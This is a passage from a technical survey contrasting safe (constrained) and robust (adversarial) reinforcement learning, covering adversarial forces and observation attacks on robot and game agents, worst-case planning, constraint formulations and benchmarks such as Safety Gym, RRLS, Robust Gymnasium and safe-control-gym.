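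The second model blends the two actions, so the robot carries out $(1-\alpha)a+\alpha\bar a$, where $a$ is the agent's choice and $\bar a$ is the adversary's. The adversary's effect is closer to a constant force, such as extra weight.

The two models look similar but have different solutions. In the first model, the agent and the adversary never act at the same time, so a deterministic policy is enough. Tessler and colleagues prove that this model is a special case of a rectangular robust MDP and that their planning algorithm converges to the optimal value. In the second, the agent may need to choose its actions at random. Suppose a robot has to dodge an obstacle straight ahead by steering anywhere from $-1$ (left) to $1$ (right), and its reward is its distance from the centre. If it always steers fully right and $\alpha = 0.1$, the adversary steers left and the reward is 0.8. If it steers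 fully left or fully right with equal probability, the adversary cannot tell which way to push, and the average reward is 0.9.

In experiments with neural networks, agents trained in either way outperformed an ordinary agent on most of the simulated robots. They often did better even when nothing disturbed them. Tessler and colleagues attribute this to regularisation, meaning that the disturbances discourage overly specialised policies. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) later studied the first model for agents that learn from repeated episodes.

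### Interfering with observations

An adversary can also leave the world alone and change what the agent sees. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, call this problem a state-adversarial MDP. In true state $s$, the adversary shows the agent some state $\hat s$ from a set $B(s)$ of nearby states. The agent acts on $\hat s$, but the world responds from $s$. For a fixed policy $\pi$, the worst-case value satisfies another Bellman equation:

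$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde V(s')\Big]$$

Finding the best policy is harder because when the agent changes its action for one observation, it changes its behaviour in every true state that the adversary can disguise as that observation. The change may help in one state and hurt in another. Zhang and colleagues prove that sometimes no stationary policy, even a randomised one, is best from every state.

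They therefore looked for a way to make the agent less sensitive to small changes in what it sees. They prove that the largest loss an attack can cause in any state is at most

$$2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\,r_{\max}\,D,$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward and $D$ is the most that an allowed disguise can change the agent's action probabilities, measured by total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions.

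The proof uses tools from constrained policy optimization, and the bound is similarly loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards between −1 and 1 and $D = 0.01$, it allows a loss of 198, while the largest possible loss is 200. The bound is still useful for choosing what to penalise. During training, the method searches for the nearby observation that would change the agent's action the most, and adds a penalty proportional to that change.

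Penalised agents lost much less reward under attack. On a simulated humanoid, an agent trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm, earned 5,271 without an attack and 884 under the strongest attack tested. An agent trained with the penalty earned 6,624 and 6,074. In the video game Pong, changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range lowered an ordinary agent's score from 21, the highest possible, to −21, the lowest, while the penalised agent still scored 21. Simply training on attacked observations worked badly. When an attack altered half of the training steps on a one-legged hopping robot, the agent earned 174 without an attack, compared with 3,168 after ordinary training.

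### Attackers that learn

The attacks in those tests followed fixed procedures. In a 2021 follow-up, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues pointed out that finding the worst attack on a fixed agent amounts to solving an MDP. The attacker's action is the change it makes to the observation, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can train such an attacker, which needs to run the agent but not to access its internals.

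These learned attackers were much stronger than earlier ones. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, an ordinary agent earned a reward of 5,687 without an attack and 268 under the best earlier attack. The learned attacker reduced the reward to −872 by making the robot walk the wrong way.

The 2021 paper then trained the agent and attacker in turns, as Pinto and colleagues had done with an attacker that applied forces. It also gave some agents a memory of past observations. The table shows the results on Ant, and its last column gives the agent's lowest reward against any of hundreds of attackers.

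| Training on Ant | No attack | Strongest attack found |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5,687 | −872 |
| Smoothness penalty | 4,292 | 2,511 |
| Learned attacker | 4,894 | 33 |
| Learned attacker and memory | 5,612 | 716 |
| Learned attacker, memory and penalty | 5,359 | 3,765 |

The learned attacker and the penalty address different weaknesses. The penalty makes the neural network less sensitive to small changes in its input, but a policy can be fragile even without a neural network. In a small grid world from the 2021 paper, an agent followed a policy that was optimal when observations were accurate, but an adversary that could shift its observed position by one square made it walk into a trap repeatedly. A policy with a small memory got almost the full reward against the same adversary. According to the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott,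 Delas and colleagues, 2024), memory makes an agent less dependent on any single observation and can help it detect changes in the environment.

An agent may still adapt to the particular attacker it trains with. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) put a different learned attacker into the same training loop and got agents that were generally more robust, although the original agents did slightly better against the kind of attacker they had trained with. The rewards in the table are therefore only upper bounds on the worst-case reward, since a better attacker could lower them.

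A guarantee has to cover every allowed disturbance, including those that no attacker has found. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) considers every true state within the perturbation budget of the current observation. For each action, the method calculates a guaranteed lower bound on the network's predicted return across these states, then takes the action with the highest bound. The guarantee applies to the network's predictions, which are assumed to be accurate.

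### When the adversary is too strong

Training an agent against a very powerful adversary can make it too cautious to be useful. Suppose reaching a goal is worth 1, a fall costs 1, and the path to the goal has ten steps with a 1% chance of falling at each. The agent reaches the goal about 90% of the time, for an expected reward of 0.81. If the adversary can raise the chance of falling to 11% at every step, the agent reaches the goal only 31% of the time. Its expected reward is then −0.38, so it does better to stay where it is and get 0.

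Rectangularity contributes to this pessimism. If only one of the ten steps could be that slippery, the agent would get through 81% of the time and should go. But a set with this restriction isn't rectangular, because what happens at one step limits what can happen at the others. Grand-Clément's notes cover sets like this under the name "lightning does not strike twice".

The smoothness penalty can also lower an agent's reward when there is no attack. In the 2021 experiments on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the penalised agent earned a reward of 3,632, about half of the ordinary agent's 7,117.

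A strong adversary can also stop the agent from learning at all. If every attempt fails, the agent gets no information about which actions are better. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make training unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the agent from doing its task. Tessler and colleagues had one clear failure, on the pole-balancing task. They suggest that the adversary may have been too strong for that task, or that the settings may have been unsuitable because they were tuned on a different robot.

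Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no single attack strength suits every state. Blurring an agent's vision in an open field may do little harm, but doing the same on a narrow bridge can make the crossing impossible. Their method adjusts the strength of the attack to the situation. Let $Q$ be the best return available after an action with no attack, and $Q_{\text{worst}}$ the best return available under the worst allowed attack. An attack is reward-preserving at level $\alpha$ if a policy adapted to it can still earn at least

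$$Q_{\text{worst}}+\alpha\,(Q-Q_{\text{worst}}).$$

If $Q = 10$, $Q_{\text{worst}} = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, the agent must still be able to obtain a reward of at least 6.8 under the attack. In one grid world, ordinary robust planning was so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal, but planning with reward-preserving attacks at $\alpha = 0.3$ reached the goal.

In larger problems, nobody knows the best return under each attack, so the method trains a network to predict the return for different attack strengths, based on a slightly outdated copy of the agent. It then looks for the strongest attack that still meets the requirement and samples the actual strength around that level, so the requirement is only approximate.

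Schott and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah by attacking the agent's observations. Agents trained at one fixed attack strength did well at that strength but not at much weaker or stronger ones. Agents trained at random strengths performed more evenly. Agents trained with the adaptive method at $\alpha = 0.6$ beat both groups at every strength tested and also earned more reward without an attack. The evidence is promising but limited, since it comes from one simulated robot with three training runs per setting and does not include attacks on the dynamics.

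The agent switches to a safer route when the gain in the worst case is more than roughly $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the loss in normal conditions, or 1.5 times with $\alpha = 0.6$. If the uncertainty set is so large that the worst attack destroys all reward on every route, no route has an advantage in the worst case, so the agent has no reason to leave its usual route, however dangerous it is.

### Harm as part of the reward

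None of these objectives includes a limit on harm. To discourage collisions, the designer has to subtract a penalty for them from the reward. In the pedestrian-avoidance task that Lütjens and colleagues used, the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.25 for a collision.

Suppose that, under the worst disturbance, a bold policy reaches the goal on 90% of runs and collides on the other 10%, while a cautious policy reaches it on 80% and runs out of time on the rest. With these rewards, the bold policy scores 0.875 and the cautious one 0.8, so a perfectly robust agent would choose the bold policy despite its collisions. A collision penalty above 1 would reverse the choice, but the designer would have to guess it in advance, as with the fixed penalties in constrained training.

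## What each line assumes can go wrong, and why the lines separated

Safe reinforcement learning mainly guards against the agent's own behaviour, while robust reinforcement learning guards against something outside the agent. They have different "threat models", the security term for descriptions of what can go wrong and how much power an attacker has, so a guarantee from one rarely carries over to the other.

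### Two sources of failure

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe dangerous behaviour as a natural consequence of trial-and-error learning, because an agent sometimes tries harmful actions while it learns. Achiam and colleagues give the example of a factory robot arm that may damage itself or injure people nearby while learning to assemble a new product. The danger can continue after training if harmful behaviour earns the most reward, as the fast route did for the car. All of these harms can occur without any outside interference with the agent.

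Robust reinforcement learning deals with problems that come from outside the agent. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) considers an attacker who makes small changes to the images a fully trained agent receives. Pinto and colleagues consider a robot that learns to walk on carpet and then has to walk on ice.

| | Safe: the agent's own behaviour | Robust: changed dynamics | Robust: attacked observations |
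|---|---|---|---|
| **Source of failure** | Exploration and reward seeking | An inaccurate model or an outside force | An attacker or a faulty sensor |
| **When it acts** | During training, and afterwards if the final policy is harmful | Mostly after training, when conditions change | Mostly after training |
| **What it can change** | The agent's actions | Forces, friction, mass or transition probabilities | What the agent sees, but not the world itself |
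| **What bounds it** | A cost threshold | An uncertainty set or a maximum force | A perturbation budget |
| **Best available guarantee** | Expected cost stays within the threshold in the training environment | Return stays above a known level for every model in the set | Predicted return stays above a known level for every change within the budget |

Of the two bounds in the fourth row, only the cost threshold limits harm directly, whatever the agent does to cause it. The perturbation budget limits the size of the disturbance, and a small disturbance can still do a lot of damage.

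Huang and colleagues demonstrated this on four Atari games. Their agents saw the last four frames of the game as 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 brightness values between 0 and 1. The attack computes whether raising or lowering each value would make the agent's preferred action less likely, then shifts every value by $\epsilon$ in that direction. In many cases, a shift of 0.001 cut the agent's score by at least half. Ordinary image files store brightness in steps of about 0.004, so saving the altered frames in that format would round away the change.

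Such tiny shifts can have a large effect because they all push the decision the same way. If every value had equal influence, the attack would have 28,224 times the effect of a single shift. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically having only $\sqrt{28{,}224} = 168$ times the effect of a single shift, so the attack would be 168 times as strong as random shifts. This helps explain why Lütjens and colleagues warned that agents trained to withstand random disturbances could still fail against deliberately constructed ones.

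The attacker does not need access to the agent either. In most of the games, attacks that Huang and colleagues calculated for one agent also significantly reduced the performance of another agent trained on the same game with a different algorithm.

The last row of the table describes the best case, and many algorithms fall short of it. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists 18 algorithms that learn by acting in the environment and use the standard limit on expected cost. One guarantees safety during training, five guarantee it only after convergence, and twelve do not guarantee it at all. Training against a learned adversary likewise gives no guarantee about disturbances the adversary never found.

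A single system can face both kinds of failure. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an adversary may tamper with a self-driving car's camera, take over its steering or brakes, or corrupt its rewards during training. The car also has to avoid crashing while it explores, even if nobody attacks it.

### When robustness was a branch of safety

Researchers did not always separate these problems. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, covered methods that ensure "reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints". They divided the field into methods that change what the agent optimises and methods that change how it explores. The first group included methods that optimise worst-case return, a trade-off between return and risk, return subject to constraints, or one of a few measures from finance.

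In their survey of safe reinforcement learning, García and Fernández classified robust MDPs under worst-case return, citing Nilim and El Ghaoui's 2005 paper. This work used the same max-min objective that robust reinforcement learning uses today. García and Fernández included it because errors in a learned model can be fatal in physical systems, where an agent may have to avoid catastrophic states even while learning.

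They also used "worst case" to mean bad luck in an environment whose probabilities are known. In an example they take from a 1994 paper by Heger, one policy earns about 311 on average but can earn as little as 44, while another always earns about 310. Maximising the worst outcome favours the second policy, even though its average return is about 1 point lower.

This criterion ignores how likely the worst outcome is. Both of the car's routes can end in a crash, so the criterion would not distinguish between crash probabilities of 0.10 and 0.01. García and Fernández report that one researcher tested a learning algorithm of this kind in a grid world with a cliff and found its extreme pessimism more harmful than helpful. A robust MDP is less extreme because it assumes the worst transition model but still averages over the random outcomes within that model.

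Constraints were only one branch of the 2015 survey, and many of them used no separate measure of harm. A typical constraint required the expected return to stay above a minimum. Others limited the return's variance or required the agent to be able to get back to its starting state. In one real application, a tax collection system for New York State had to respect legal, business and resource constraints.

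### How "safe" came to mean constrained

Achiam and colleagues cited the 2015 survey as an overview of safety, but chose constraints as "a natural way to incorporate safety". They did not say that other approaches fell outside the field. Two years later, Ray and colleagues proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard framework for safe exploration. They wanted designers to specify safety separately from task performance.

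This ruled out much of what the 2015 survey had included. Ray and colleagues reject safety criteria that depend only on the return, such as a minimum return or a limit on its variance, because these do not distinguish doing the task badly from doing harm. Their list does not include robust MDPs, but the same objection would apply to them, because worst-case return also depends only on the return.

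Research on alignment, the problem of making an agent behave as its user intends, raised another objection. A designer can get a cost function wrong just as easily as a reward function, so constraints might only move the problem from one to the other. They replied that methods for learning rewards from human feedback can learn costs too. They also conjectured that costs would transfer better between tasks. For example, a reward for assembling one product may be useless for another, but a cost for hitting a person applies to both.

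The narrower meaning had spread by 2022, when Yang, Simão and colleagues wrote in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* that using a separate safety cost and limiting its expected value was "becoming standard practice". They called their method "Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic", but "worst case" here means the unluckiest runs, not an adversary. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* mentions the categories from 2015 and then covers only constraints. Kushwaha and colleagues describe a similar shift, from early work on worst-case and risk-sensitive objectives to later methods that enforce constraints during learning.

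### How "robust" came to mean adversarial

Pinto and colleagues started with the aim of maximising the average return under the worst few per cent of possible conditions, a measure called conditional value at risk. If ten equally likely simulators give returns of 1, 2 and so on up to 10, the overall average is 5.5, but the average of the worst 20% is 1.5. This aim was close to the older idea of safety, and García and Fernández had included an algorithm that used the same measure in their review of safe reinforcement learning.

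The worst conditions are hard to find by sampling, so Pinto and colleagues used their adversary to produce them. The adversary's maximum force replaced the percentage as the control on how bad the training conditions were. The adversary gained nothing from harm that did not lower the agent's return. Pinto and colleagues used "robust" to mean both that the agent could resist this adversary and that training succeeded from different random starting points.

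Work on attacks against an agent's observations grew out of image recognition, where researchers had found that tiny changes to a picture could make a neural network misclassify it. Huang and colleagues applied a method from that field to reinforcement learning. They discuss earlier work on security and attacks on machine learning, but not safe reinforcement learning. They measured damage by how much the agent's score fell, and left defences to future research.

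Researchers in both lines worried about imperfect simulators but responded in opposite ways. Pinto and colleagues considered training in the real world too expensive and dangerous, so they kept training in simulation and used an adversary to make up for the simulator's errors. Ray and colleagues expected that some things, such as human behaviour, would be too hard to simulate and that more training would move into the real world, where mistakes during learning can do harm.

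This difference may have contributed to the split, although this explanation appears in neither paper. When an agent trains in a simulator, the main worry is that the real world may differ from the simulator, whereas the main worry when it trains in the real world is its early mistakes.

### Tools that solve one problem but not the other

The two lines may also have separated for a mathematical reason. Kitamura and colleagues compare which standard methods work for which problems. They have since withdrawn their main result, but the two rows below are based on older work.

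| Method | Ordinary MDP | Constrained MDP | Robust MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic programming | Yes | No | Yes, if rectangular |
| Linear programming | Yes | Yes | No |

A "no" means that the method is unsuitable or lacks a guarantee, not that anyone has proved it can never work.

Constraints are hard to handle with dynamic programming because a limit on total cost links otherwise unrelated states. Suppose half of the car's trips pass through junction A and half through junction B. At both junctions, the crash probability is 0.10 on the fast route and 0.01 on the slow one. The fast route earns 4 more points than the slow one at A and 8 more at B, and the average crash probability over all trips must not exceed 0.05.

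The best policy always takes the slow route at A and takes the fast route at B with probability 8/9. If every trip went through A, the best policy would take the fast route there with probability 4/9. The right choice at A therefore depends on what is available at B, even though no trip passes through both. Dynamic programming does not account for this because it chooses the action in each state based only on what can happen afterwards. A Lagrange multiplier restores the connection by applying the same penalty to a crash at both junctions.

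In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Trustworthy AI*, Wei (2026) describes this difficulty as the lack of a Bellman equation for the optimal policy and connects it to the need for randomised policies.

Linear programming is hard to apply to uncertain models. In the programme for a constrained MDP, the number of arrivals in a state is a known probability multiplied by an unknown number of visits. If the agent moves from a corridor to a room with probability 0.8 and $\gamma = 0.9$, then $x$ visits to the corridor lead to $0.72x$ arrivals in the room. If Nature can choose the probability $p$, the number of arrivals is $0.9px$, which is a product of two unknowns, so the problem is no longer linear.

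The table's "no" for robust MDPs is now partly out of date, because Zhong and Ye's 2026 linear programme handles several common rectangular sets.

A researcher who wanted to add a constraint to a robust planner, or uncertainty to a constrained one, therefore had to give up the planner's main tool. Kitamura and colleagues observe that researchers addressed the two needs separately and explain why the combined problem is hard to solve. This difficulty may have kept the fields apart, but this is an inference.

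Exact planning methods are also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because they cannot explain why neural-network research divided in the same way. Constrained policy optimization is a version of trust region policy optimization, a general method for training neural networks, which Pinto and colleagues used to train both the agent and the adversary. The split did not strictly divide researchers either, since Pieter Abbeel co-authored both the constrained policy optimization paper and the paper on attacking Atari agents.

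### Which field contains the other

Surveys still differ on how the fields are related. The 2015 survey put robust MDPs inside safe reinforcement learning. The 2024 survey of adversarial training by Schott and colleagues does the reverse, listing safe reinforcement learning as one of three ways to make an agent more robust. The other two are to use general techniques, such as better network designs, and to train with attacks or detect them. Schott and colleagues consider shields and constraints suitable for well-controlled environments, where experts can identify the dangers in advance and measure the uncertainties.

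Xu and colleagues count robustness, safety and generalisation (the ability to cope with new situations) as parts of trustworthiness, and observe that earlier surveys mostly covered only one of the three. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) reviews safety and robustness as a single area.

Even a single text can blur the distinction between safety and robustness. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, defines safety as preventing actions with undesirable or catastrophic results, and robustness as reliable performance when the model is uncertain or an adversary interferes. The thesis then presents learning safe policies as a response to adversarial attacks. One example is a method that enforces constraints in a constrained MDP, which concerns safety by Shao's definitions. Another is the method by Lütjens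 and colleagues for choosing actions when an adversary may have altered the observations, which mainly concerns robustness.

Under these classifications, a method labelled "safe" may limit harm in a fixed environment, secure a high worst-case return or defend against attacks. To find out which guarantee it provides, a reader has to check what it measures and what it allows to change.

### Safety as a game in control theory

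The division is much less clear in control theory, which studies how to steer physical systems. Gu, Yang and colleagues note in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* that safe control has a long history, while research on safe reinforcement learning algorithms is still at an early stage. Some of this older work treats safety as a game. In Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, for example, a controller acts to keep a system out of forbidden states while a bounded disturbance pushes it toward them.

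The car that needed 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second may need 50 metres if the road can reduce its braking from 5 to 4 metres per second squared. At that speed, a car 45 metres from the wall is therefore safe without the disturbance but may crash with it. The robust invariant set excludes this state because it contains only states from which the car can stay safe under any braking reduction the road can cause.

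The opponent in this game is a safety adversary, unlike the performance adversary that Pinto and colleagues trained.

### Adversaries that choose the rewards or costs

In online learning, the study of agents that must perform well while they learn, "adversary" has another meaning. In an online constrained MDP with adversarial rewards or costs, the transition probabilities usually stay fixed, but an adversary may choose a new reward or cost function for every episode. The agent commits to a policy before it finds out what the adversary has chosen. The changes are usually not limited to a small perturbation budget, so the values can move from one end of their allowed range to the other. The adversary may represent something with no hostile intent, such as unpredictable prices or traffic.

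Researchers judge the agent by its regret, which is the difference between its total return and that of the best fixed policy chosen in hindsight from those that respect the limit. With $r_k$ and $c_k$ for the reward and cost functions in episode $k$, and $\pi_k$ for the agent's policy, the regret and total violation after $K$ episodes are

$$\max_{\pi}\sum_{k=1}^{K}J_{r_k}(\pi)-\sum_{k=1}^{K}J_{r_k}(\pi_k)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_{c_k}(\pi_k)-d\big).$$

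The aim is for cumulative regret and any cumulative constraint violation to grow more slowly than the number of episodes, so that the average of each shrinks towards zero.

This can lead to different behaviour from robust planning. Suppose the car makes 100 trips. The slow route always earns 6, while the fast route earns 10 on 60 trips and 2 on the other 40. The crash probabilities stay at 0.10 and 0.01, so the limit of 0.05 still allows the fast route on at most 4/9 of trips. A planner that prepares for the worst reward always takes the slow route and earns 600. The best fixed policy in hindsight takes the fast route with probability 4/9 and earns about 636 on average. An online learner that earns 620 has a regret of about 16, even though it earns 20 more than the robust planner.

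Wei reports an "order-optimal" algorithm for the adversarial setting, meaning that its regret grows at the slowest possible rate, ignoring constant factors. The algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from experience. Wei's Triple-Q algorithm, for online learning more generally, learns to predict future reward and cost without building a model of the environment. It also records constraint violations in a virtual queue, which plays a similar role to a Lagrange multiplier. Its estimates are optimistic about reward and pessimistic about the constraint. Wei reports that Triple-Q has no constraint violations and that its regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Wei also reports that later work extended it to environments that change over time.

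If the adversary can also choose the costs, an agent may be unable to stay within the limit in every episode. Suppose the crash probabilities double without warning on the first trip. A car that takes the fast route with probability 4/9 then has a crash probability of 0.10 on that trip, and it cannot respond until the next one. A bound on total violation allows an excess like this in a single episode but limits how much the excesses add up to over many episodes.

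## How each line measures success

Researchers in both lines test their agents on many of the same simulated robots, but they record different results. Papers on safe reinforcement learning usually report return and cost in an undisturbed simulator, while papers on robust reinforcement learning usually report only return, in a simulator with changed physics or an attacker.

### Obstacle courses with a cost limit

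OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (Ray and colleagues, 2019), an early standard test for constrained agents, combines three robots with three tasks. The robots are a point that can turn and move, a small car, and a four-legged walker called Doggo. They must reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons, or push a box to a series of places, while avoiding dangerous areas, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes at random in every episode, so a robot cannot memorise a safe route.

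The cost is 1 at any step where the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues limit the average total cost to 25 per 1,000-step episode, so the robot may be unsafe on up to 2.5% of steps on average. The cost measures time rather than severity, so a total of 25 can mean 25 brief contacts with vases or one long stay in a dangerous area.

Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the final policy's average return, its average total cost, and the average cost per step over all of training. The last of these measures harm done while learning. They rank any agent that meets the cost limit above any agent that breaks it, whatever their returns.

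This rule ranks constrained policy optimization (CPO) below a Lagrangian version of PPO. Across the 18 tasks with constraints, CPO earned 78% of the return of standard PPO, which ignores costs, and its excess cost over the limit was 59% of PPO's. The Lagrangian version earned only 24% of PPO's return, but its excess was under 3% of PPO's. On the Doggo tasks, the Lagrangian version earned almost no reward, so a low cost can mean that an agent has learned to do very little.

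In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the suite after its underlying software lost support. They added a racing car and a four-legged "ant", tasks with speed limits, camera input and teams of agents. They also published a library of 16 algorithms. The table shows some of their results for PointGoal1, in which the point robot must reach goals while avoiding dangerous areas. The first column of numbers shows each return divided by PPO's, and the second shows each cost divided by the limit of 25.

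| Algorithm | Return relative to PPO | Cost relative to limit | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (no constraint) | 1.00 | 1.93 | 48 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 1.10 | 28 |
| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.72 | 0.91 | 23 |
| PCPO, a projection method related to CPO | 0.71 | 0.82 | 21 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.47 | 1.50 | 38 |

The best algorithm in such a table is the one with the highest return among those with a cost of at most 1. Here, that is TRPO with a multiplier. CPO has a higher return, but achieves it by exceeding the cost limit. PCPO has a lower cost than TRPO with a multiplier and only a slightly lower return, so with only a few training runs per algorithm, the order of the two could easily change.

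Normalising returns against PPO's can also mislead. On one box-pushing task, a constrained algorithm has a relative return of 5.30, probably because PPO learned the task badly.

Results depend on the implementation as well as the algorithm. Ji and colleagues compared their implementations with older ones, and on PointGoal1 their Lagrangian PPO exceeded the cost limit by 50%, while an older implementation of the same method stayed 23% below it. On the speed-limit tasks, 4 of their 48 single-agent results are over the limit, including one at 2.38 times the limit, although they write that every safe algorithm kept its average cost within it.

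All of these results come from an undisturbed simulator. The random layouts test whether an agent can handle new arrangements of obstacles, but the robot's body, motors and sensors are the same in testing as in training.

### Changed bodies, forces and sensors

Robustness tests typically use simulated walkers and runners and change something that the safety suites keep fixed. Xu and colleagues describe early benchmarks that varied a robot's mass, joint damping and ground friction. Others changed the weather and traffic in a driving simulator.

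*RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) turned this practice into a standard suite of six tasks. For a two-legged walker, the hardest setting varies ground friction from 0.1 to 4 (normally 0.7), torso mass from 0.1 to 5 (normally 3.53) and thigh mass from 0.1 to 6 (normally 3.93). An evenly spaced grid of simulators covers these ranges, so ten values of each quantity would give 1,000 simulators. The trained agent runs several times in each one, and researchers report its lowest and average scores over the grid. The suite also has a version in which an adversary pushes on parts of the robot's body.

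The table averages results over five tasks, with ten training runs per method. Scores are rescaled so that an ordinary agent gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1. M2TD3 trains the agent against an adversary that picks the physical parameters.

| Training method | Lowest return on the grid | Average return on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 |
| Random physics in every episode | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| Adversary that applies forces (Pinto and colleagues) | 0.33 | −0.30 |
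| Adversary that blends in its own action (Tessler and colleagues) | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| M2TD3 | 1 | 1 |

Training with an adversary did not guarantee robustness. Randomising the physics gave better worst-case results than training against an adversary that applied forces, and the best average results of all the methods. Agents trained against interference with their actions did worse than ordinary agents, perhaps because the test changed masses and friction instead. These differences are uncertain because results varied widely between training runs, especially on the task where a humanoid has to stand up.

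*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) provides a library that combines attacks on observations with defences. The paper tests six agents on a lunar landing game and a highway driving task at perturbation budgets of 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05. An agent's score is the area under its curve of return against budget, divided by the area for the unattacked agent. One landing agent scored 0.59 under the attack that hurt it most, and averaging its last three observations raised this to 0.75. A detector meant to replace suspicious observations did far more damage than the attacks, with scores of about −2 for another landing agent.

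The area under the curve of return against attack budget can be high even when the agent does badly at the largest budget. An agent whose return is 100 at the first three budgets, 90 at the fourth and 20 at the fifth scores 0.76, although the strongest attack cuts its return by four-fifths.

The library can record safety violations and how often episodes end early, but the published comparison of attacks and defences gives only returns. One highway agent scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and every defence. Mohan and colleagues take the highway results as a sign of robustness, but an agent that ignored its observations and always took the same action could get the same scores. Readers also can't tell from the returns how often the car crashed.

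### A robustness suite with safety tasks

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of disturbances. Its suite, Robust-Gymnasium, has over 60 basic tasks in eleven sets, including walking robots, robot arms, dexterous hands, mazes and teams of agents. One set has nine tasks with safety constraints, such as speed limits and a requirement not to fall.

A researcher builds a test in three steps:

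1. Choose a basic task.
2. Choose what to disturb. An observation disruptor changes the state or reward that the agent sees, an action disruptor changes the action it carries out, and an environment disruptor changes the robot or its surroundings.
3. Choose how and when the disturbance acts. It can be random noise, a deliberate attack, a change in the robot's body or a change outside it, and it can occur at every step or only occasionally, during training and testing or during testing alone.

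Training with or without noise makes a large difference. In experiments with a simulated running robot, two standard algorithms lost return faster as noise increased if they had trained without noise than if they had trained with it.

Although the suite includes constraints, the stated objective for every disturbed task is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k(s_k,\tilde a_k)\Big],$$

where $T$ is the length of the episode and $\tilde a_k$ is the action after any disturbance. The formula has no cost and no threshold, so an agent could score well on it while breaking every limit in the safety tasks.

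Gu and colleagues ran one experiment that measured cost under disturbance. They trained CRPO, the algorithm that switches between reward and cost steps, and a related method called PCRPO on Walker2d, a two-legged walker. In some runs they added noise to the robot's actions, and in others to the costs it observed. The noise was Gaussian, with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 0.15 or 0.3. CRPO's performance degraded quickly, but PCRPO performed better with noise than without it. Gu and colleagues suggest that some disturbance during training may help.

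This experiment had no adversary, although the paper labels some of its Gaussian-noise experiments as attacks. The noise was untargeted and did not depend on what the robot was doing. It was also present throughout training, so both algorithms could adapt to it. The result therefore does not show how a constrained agent trained in a simulator without disturbances would behave when one first appeared.

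The suite includes a deliberate attacker, a large language model that receives a description of the task and the current state and reward, then returns a false state for the agent to act on. It reduced a four-legged robot's return more than random noise from the same range did, and attacking every 100 steps reduced it more than attacking every 500. The robot had trained with PPO and had no cost limit.

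In their survey of adversarial training, Schott and colleagues describe both this suite and the one by Zouitine and colleagues as new and not yet widely used. Results from different robustness papers are therefore often hard to compare.

### Constraints and disturbances together

Control engineers had already combined the two kinds of test in one package, *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021). It simulates a cart balancing a pole, a drone that moves only up and down, and a drone that moves in a vertical plane. Users can limit the state or the control input at every step, rather than on average. They can also disturb the controls, the sensors or the physics, or connect a learned adversary that pushes the robot.

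They used the package to compare reinforcement learning with controllers that start from a physical model. One such controller, GP-MPC, plans several steps ahead and learns to correct errors in its model. They gave GP-MPC a model with parameters overestimated by 150%. Even so, PPO and another standard learning algorithm needed about 1,000 seconds of simulated experience to match GP-MPC's performance before any learning. GP-MPC then reached its best performance with at most a tenth of the data those two algorithms used. The simulator runs 10 to 20 times faster than real time, so 1,000 seconds of experience takes under two minutes to collect, but on a real robot it would mean about 17 minutes of poor control.

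Yuan and colleagues measured safety as the fraction of time the cart-pole spent outside its limits. After training, GP-MPC, PPO with a "safety layer" that corrects its actions, and a learned safety filter all did about equally well. PPO alone reduced its violations during training but still did worse than GP-MPC and the filter. In a harder test, a drone had to follow a path that went outside its permitted area. GP-MPC followed the path less accurately to stay inside the area, while PPO with the safety layer struggled to both follow the path and stay inside.

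In one cart-pole study, researchers measured robustness by changing the length of the pole and adding noise to the force on the cart. An agent trained against a population of adversaries handled the noise well but was less robust to changes in pole length. Model-based controllers handled changes in pole length better than the learned agents did but had no advantage against the noise.

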